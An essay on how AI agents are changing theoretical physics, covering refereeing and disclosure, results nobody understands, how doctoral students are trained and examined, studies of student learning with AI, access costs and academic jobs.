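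A commenter on the Not Even Wrong blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* claimed that a large publisher had started using AI to write referee reports. If that is common, a journal could repeat the mistake of trusting a result because two models agree on it. The models in this case are a year old, though, and current ones might do better.

In the paper's acknowledgement, Hsu says he used AI "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", but according to his podcast, the main idea came from GPT-5. Another commenter found the difference surprising and thought it might break the journal's rules. Woit reports that others thought the model should have been a co-author. Oppenheim and Kajuri praise Hsu for being open about the model's role, which he also described in a companion paper. But someone who reads only the journal article would not learn where the idea came from. A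 useful disclosure would identify the steps the model contributed, as *Stringy Corrections from Gravity* does by including the model's original output.

### Correct results that nobody understands

Better refereeing would not help with a correct result that nobody can follow. Kenneth Chang reports that some experts fear they soon won't understand what computers are proving, much as Isaac Newton would be lost in modern mathematics. Demers's principle wouldn't necessarily keep such a result out of print. The Yang–Mills committee could validate a proof with Lean without fully understanding it.

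This matters little for some purposes. Physicists can use the five-loop correction to the electron's magnetic moment without picturing every diagram that contributes to it. But they know the rules that produce those diagrams and roughly how large the neglected terms should be. They would lose much more if they had a formula and no idea why it worked.

Suppose an AI gave physicists the formula for a pendulum's period without the derivation, and they confirmed it on dozens of pendulums with narrow swings. They would have good reason to trust it, but they would not know that it assumes a small angle. They would discover the error only when a clock with a wide swing ran slow.

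An AI that finds a result may also be able to explain it. A theorist commenting as Moshe on Woit's blog says that AI is very good at breaking highly mathematical subjects down into explicit examples, and Woit has found it useful for technical questions that the literature hardly discusses. But an anonymous commenter noticed that ChatGPT's explanations seemed knowledgeable on subjects the commenter didn't know well and rather shallow on familiar ones, so they may have been equally shallow on both.

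Physicists can test whether they understand an explanation by changing the problem slightly and predicting the new answer before the agent calculates it. For instance, someone who understands the pendulum formula should be able to predict that a wider swing will take longer, even if they can't say by how much.

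## Training physicists when AI does the calculations

Physicists learn to recognise a wrong formula or a shallow explanation largely by doing calculations themselves. According to 虎嗅网's retelling of the interviews, calculation was a rite of passage in the profession before AI. Young physicists made their names through it and developed the intuition they would need for bigger questions. Raju went into physics after showing talent at the International Physics Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

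Chandra and colleagues point out that universities also select people by their problem-solving, through graduate admission and doctoral qualifying exams. Students then do a first research project, often an adapted calculation like those in Raju's test, which teaches them a technique and may yield a paper to show future employers. GPT-6 Astra now solves nearly all such problems by itself.

A first paper is therefore no longer good evidence that its author can calculate. A supervised exam still provides that evidence, but skill at exam problems may never have been a good predictor of research ability. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2019 study which found that typical admissions criteria for physics doctorates do not predict who will finish.

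### What students learn from routine work

According to 虎嗅网, Karch says that people who do enough mechanical problems eventually understand the concepts behind them. He doesn't see how young physicists could skip this step by leaving all their everyday calculations to AI.

The pendulum shows how routine work can teach a concept that a student would not learn by only reading an agent's answer of 2.153 seconds. To calculate the period of a wide swing, the student replaces sin θ with θ − θ³/6 instead of just θ, and sees that a wide swing takes longer because the force pulling the bob back is weaker than the simple formula assumes. The student can then predict that a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches will take less time over a wide oscillation than a narrow one.

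The mathematician Terence Tao has a similar worry. In *陶哲轩发出预警，AI会让我们失去下一代科学家吗？* (2026), a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, he compares mathematics to a long hike and AI to a helicopter that drops people near the destination. The passengers miss what hikers see along the way, which may matter more than the destination. If AI replaced graduate students, Tao says, it could produce papers at their level, but there would be no next generation of scientists.

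However, much of what students do teaches them little physics. Demers told Quanta Magazine that a new undergraduate in her group might take five months to make a meaningful plot. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) argues that graduate work in that field has become synonymous with writing code, which distracts students from learning to be physicists. Some American doctoral programmes once required German because important papers were written in it. Demers compares that requirement to the skills that physicists now have to reconsider. It is harder to decide whether to drop long algebra than German, because students also learn physics by doing the algebra.

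*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), a review, argues that AI may not be comparable to the calculators students have used for decades, because a calculator carries out one narrow procedure and leaves the thinking to the student. An AI agent can do the thinking too. For Raju's Page time problem, Astra had to find the right paper, adapt its equations and choose a numerical method, which is most of what a student would have learned from the exercise.

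### Experiments with students

Researchers have not yet tested how leaving calculations to an AI agent affects doctoral students in theoretical physics. The closest experiments involve undergraduates and easier tasks.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) describes an experiment in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it under supervision. The researchers randomly chose who could use AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and another a week later. Students with access to AI scored higher on both tests, but by a smaller margin on the second. The advantage lasted for those who had used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had let it write for them.

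The review describes two experiments on learning to program that found a similar split. On average, students with a language model learned as much as students without one. But those who asked it for solutions covered more material and understood less of it, while those who asked for explanations understood more. An average can hide such a split because the gains and losses cancel out.

These comparisons between kinds of use are weaker evidence than the comparison between students with and without AI, because students who ask for explanations may already be more interested in the subject and would then have learned more anyway. Assigning some students to use AI only for explanations and others only for solutions would separate the effect of interest from the effect of how students use AI.

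Studies in physics itself are small. *Help or Hype?* (2025), which examines how students in introductory university physics prompt AI on graded problems, summarizes several earlier ones. In a survey of 40 students, 82.5 percent valued AI's ability to explain concepts, but 54 percent would also rely on it to solve problems directly. In another study, 39 science and engineering students used either ChatGPT-3.5 or a search engine, and the ChatGPT users did significantly worse. ChatGPT-3.5 was bad at physics, so this result is weak evidence about students in 2026. With a current model, the ChatGPT users would probably do better, but that wouldn't show that they had learned more.

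*Leveraging generative artificial intelligence for simulation-based physics experiments* (Ben-Zion, 2025) compared three versions of a laboratory class on electric potentials for life-science students. One group used physical equipment, another used a ready-made simulator, and the third had AI build a simulation, then refined and validated it. Both simulation groups did significantly better than the equipment group on a test of the concepts, and the version of the class accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in scores. Since the ready-made simulator helped too, the benefit may have come from simulation in general rather than from AI.

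Fredly, Odden and Zwickl (2026), in *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling*, interviewed 19 undergraduates who had just finished an open-ended programming assignment. The students who used AI productively gave it small steps and consistently checked its formulas, explanations and code. Schwartz arrived at similar rules while supervising Claude, but he already knew what a correct formula looked like.

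Doctoral students seem to recognise both the benefit and the risk of using AI. According to Yicai, the journal *Nature* surveyed almost 3,800 of them across all subjects. Three quarters thought AI made their study and research more efficient, and 65 percent worried that it would weaken their ability to think, research and write. At least 40 percent must therefore have held both views.

### Raju's pause and the work students find

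According to 虎嗅网's retelling, Raju has stopped taking doctoral students for now because he first wants to see what they would face. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman has done the same. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that he feared starting a conventional research project now could prepare a student for a career that may no longer exist in recognisable form.

The caution is understandable, because a doctorate often takes about five years and Raju won't predict how physicists will work more than a few months ahead. But if many supervisors stopped admitting students, physics would have fewer people like Schwartz in twenty years, when it might still need them. He could recognise the wrong theorem in Claude's draft because he had spent years on such calculations. Nobody has counted how many supervisors have stopped, and two well-known cases are too few to show a trend.

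Some students already earn money by writing questions for training AI models. 虎嗅网 reports that data companies pay them 80 to 100 dollars an hour. Ten hours a week would bring in 800 to 1,000 dollars, a large addition to a typical student's income. Karch calls it good extra money but points out that it isn't a career and doesn't come with health insurance. The demand may not last, because companies need questions their models can't yet answer, and Raju's contributors had already run out of harder questions with known solutions.

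### Physicists who would like to start now

Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor, thinks there has never been a better time to be a physicist and wishes he were a graduate student now, Chang reports. At a Harvard panel in April 2026, Brenner predicted that students would no longer earn doctorates for boring projects that machines can do faster. They would have to "try to answer questions about the world that are important and meaningful", according to Pattison. The astronomer Douglas Finkbeiner added that every answer raises three more questions, so science may need more people.

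Brenner also leads research on AI for science at Google, and Finkbeiner was on leave from Harvard to work at Anthropic. Both are established professors who don't have to look for a first job. Rodrigo Córdova Rosado, a postdoctoral researcher on the same panel, had used AI to build a translator for the Osage language within hours. He was just as impressed by the technology, but he warned of "teaching a generation to never learn how to think".

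Age does not determine how physicists feel about AI, though. APS News' *How are physicists feeling about AI?* (2026) quotes Theodore MacMillan, a doctoral student at Stanford, who sees "such an incredible opportunity". Klebanov's students at Princeton tell him that AI is rapidly getting smarter, and they are too excited to sleep properly. 虎嗅网's second article describes young physicists who lie awake worrying about their future.

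Being excited by a conversation with a language model is weak evidence of learning from it. Demers has heard from colleagues that experts enjoy discussing ideas with a model, but she thinks this is dangerous for beginners, who may not notice when the conversation goes wrong. She remembers feeling humiliated as a graduate student when she had to ask people how something worked, but the conversations that followed taught her physics and connected her to colleagues. A student who asks a model avoids the embarrassment but misses those conversations.

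The usual career advice is to learn to choose good problems. Chua reports that the Denver session where Schwartz and Ginsberg disagreed, on "future-proofing your science career", drew a crowd of early-stage physicists. According to APS News, Schwartz told them that once somebody specifies a problem clearly, "the solution will be almost automatic". But both speakers thought AI might be able to generate good questions within a decade. If so, the advice could be out of date by the time a student starting a doctorate now looks for a permanent job.

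### Exercises, examinations and first projects

Supervisors can still assign calculations that an agent could do, as long as everyone understands the purpose. Chandra and colleagues write that problems like theirs are no longer suitable for starting researchers unless the only aim is to work through them. For example, a student could calculate the Page time of a black string without an agent and use Astra's answer only to check the result.

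This separates learning from research, but it takes away one of the rewards, because the same exercise used to give the student both a technique and a paper. If it now gives only the technique, the first paper has to come from a more ambitious project, probably later, and committees that count papers would have to judge young physicists differently. *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* suggests giving more weight to seminars, clear exposition, teaching, refereeing and mentoring younger students. Most of these are harder to compare between candidates than publication lists.

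Tao told an audience that weekly homework fits the AI era less and less well, and he now relies more on projects and oral examinations. An examiner can ask a follow-up question that a student who copied the answer hasn't prepared for. With the pendulum, the examiner might ask whether the 7 percent difference in period between a wide and a narrow swing would change on the Moon. It wouldn't, because the Moon's weaker gravity lengthens both periods by the same factor. But oral examinations take much more of a teacher's time than marking homework, especially in large classes.

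First projects can also start closer to the interesting physics. Demers hopes that students who spend less time on faulty code will have more time to learn which questions are interesting and how to answer them. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* proposes that students should understand their analysis code and be able to validate an agent's contribution, but need not write every line themselves. Karch's objection applies here too, because students may not be able to validate a kind of work they have never done. The safest order is probably the one the economist Philippe Aghion recommends in Yicai's report, in which students learn to read and calculate without AI before using it with a teacher's guidance.

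So far these are mostly proposals and the choices of individual teachers. Demers says that physicists haven't yet worked out which skills students need.

### Who can pay for harder problems

Theoretical physics used to be cheap compared with experiments. Chandra and colleagues say that this let theorists at poor universities compete with those at rich ones. They expect more advanced problems to need greater resources and worry about who will be able to work on them.

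Many departments could afford the few thousand dollars that the nine-loop amplitude cost, but hardly any could spend 15 million dollars on one problem, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes.

Cheap AI calculations may make physics more equal. Before modern agents, a student who wanted help with the Page time problem had to find one of the few experts who could solve it. Now the student can get a correct answer from an agent for less than two dollars.

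*Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) describes graduate students and postdoctoral researchers as the most natural early users of AI, but says they face the greatest financial and institutional barriers. Companies have given free access to well-known professors such as Karch and Schwartz, who probably need the help least. A department could partly correct this imbalance by buying a shared allowance of tokens and reserving some of it for students. The *Blueprint* also recommends that graduate students learn the principles behind AI tools, which would help them judge when an expensive run is worth the money.

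### Hiring, grants and custom

In February 2026, Von Hippel argued in 4gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* that even an AI that could do all of a theorist's work would not immediately take the theorist's job. Jared Kaplan, a former theoretical physicist who co-founded Anthropic, had suggested that AI might write papers as good as Witten's within three years. Von Hippel accepted this for the sake of argument and asked who would lose their job.

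An AI as good as Witten wouldn't replace Witten himself, because he is retired and has no salary to cut. Universities wouldn't simply replace professors with software either. They budget separately for people and equipment, create new posts in areas their current researchers find promising, and want to hire people who can win grants, which an AI can't apply for. Von Hippel thinks politicians and officials may use AI as a reason to cut funding, but they could do that long before it was as good as Witten, since people who already want cuts rarely wait for careful estimates.

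Physicists could also use AI to replace much of their own work. Von Hippel expects the speed of this change to vary by subfield, with some forbidding AI content and others judging people by how much they can produce with it. Rich enthusiasts might build AI physicists too, but would mostly have them work on topics the enthusiasts had heard of. Von Hippel has done writing work for one such enthusiast, whose foundation is trying to build an AI physicist.

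The argument about jobs is convincing for professors but weaker for students. Many American professors pay doctoral students out of research grants, and might be able to spend some of that money on AI tokens instead. Raju's pause shows that one supervisor can close a route into the profession without the university deciding to. Submissions to hep-th rose quickly after April, which suggests that custom has slowed physicists' own use of AI less than von Hippel's argument might imply.

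Other pressures are already reducing the number of students. Feder (2026), in *Young scientists in US reconsider their future*, reports that enrolment in American physics doctorates fell by 8 percent in autumn 2025 and, on early figures, by a further 13 to 18 percent in autumn 2026, a total fall of 20 to 25 percent in two years. Most of the fall comes from a drop in international students, at a time of uncertainty about visas and research funding. Among graduates without American citizenship, 29 percent of those who graduated in 2024–25 left the country, up from 16 percent a year earlier.

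More than 100 American colleges and universities have also stopped offering a physics degree since 2008, according to *Physics departments face widespread closures* (Venzon, 2026). These closures began long before language models could do physics. Theorists lose jobs as a result, because many earn their salaries by teaching.
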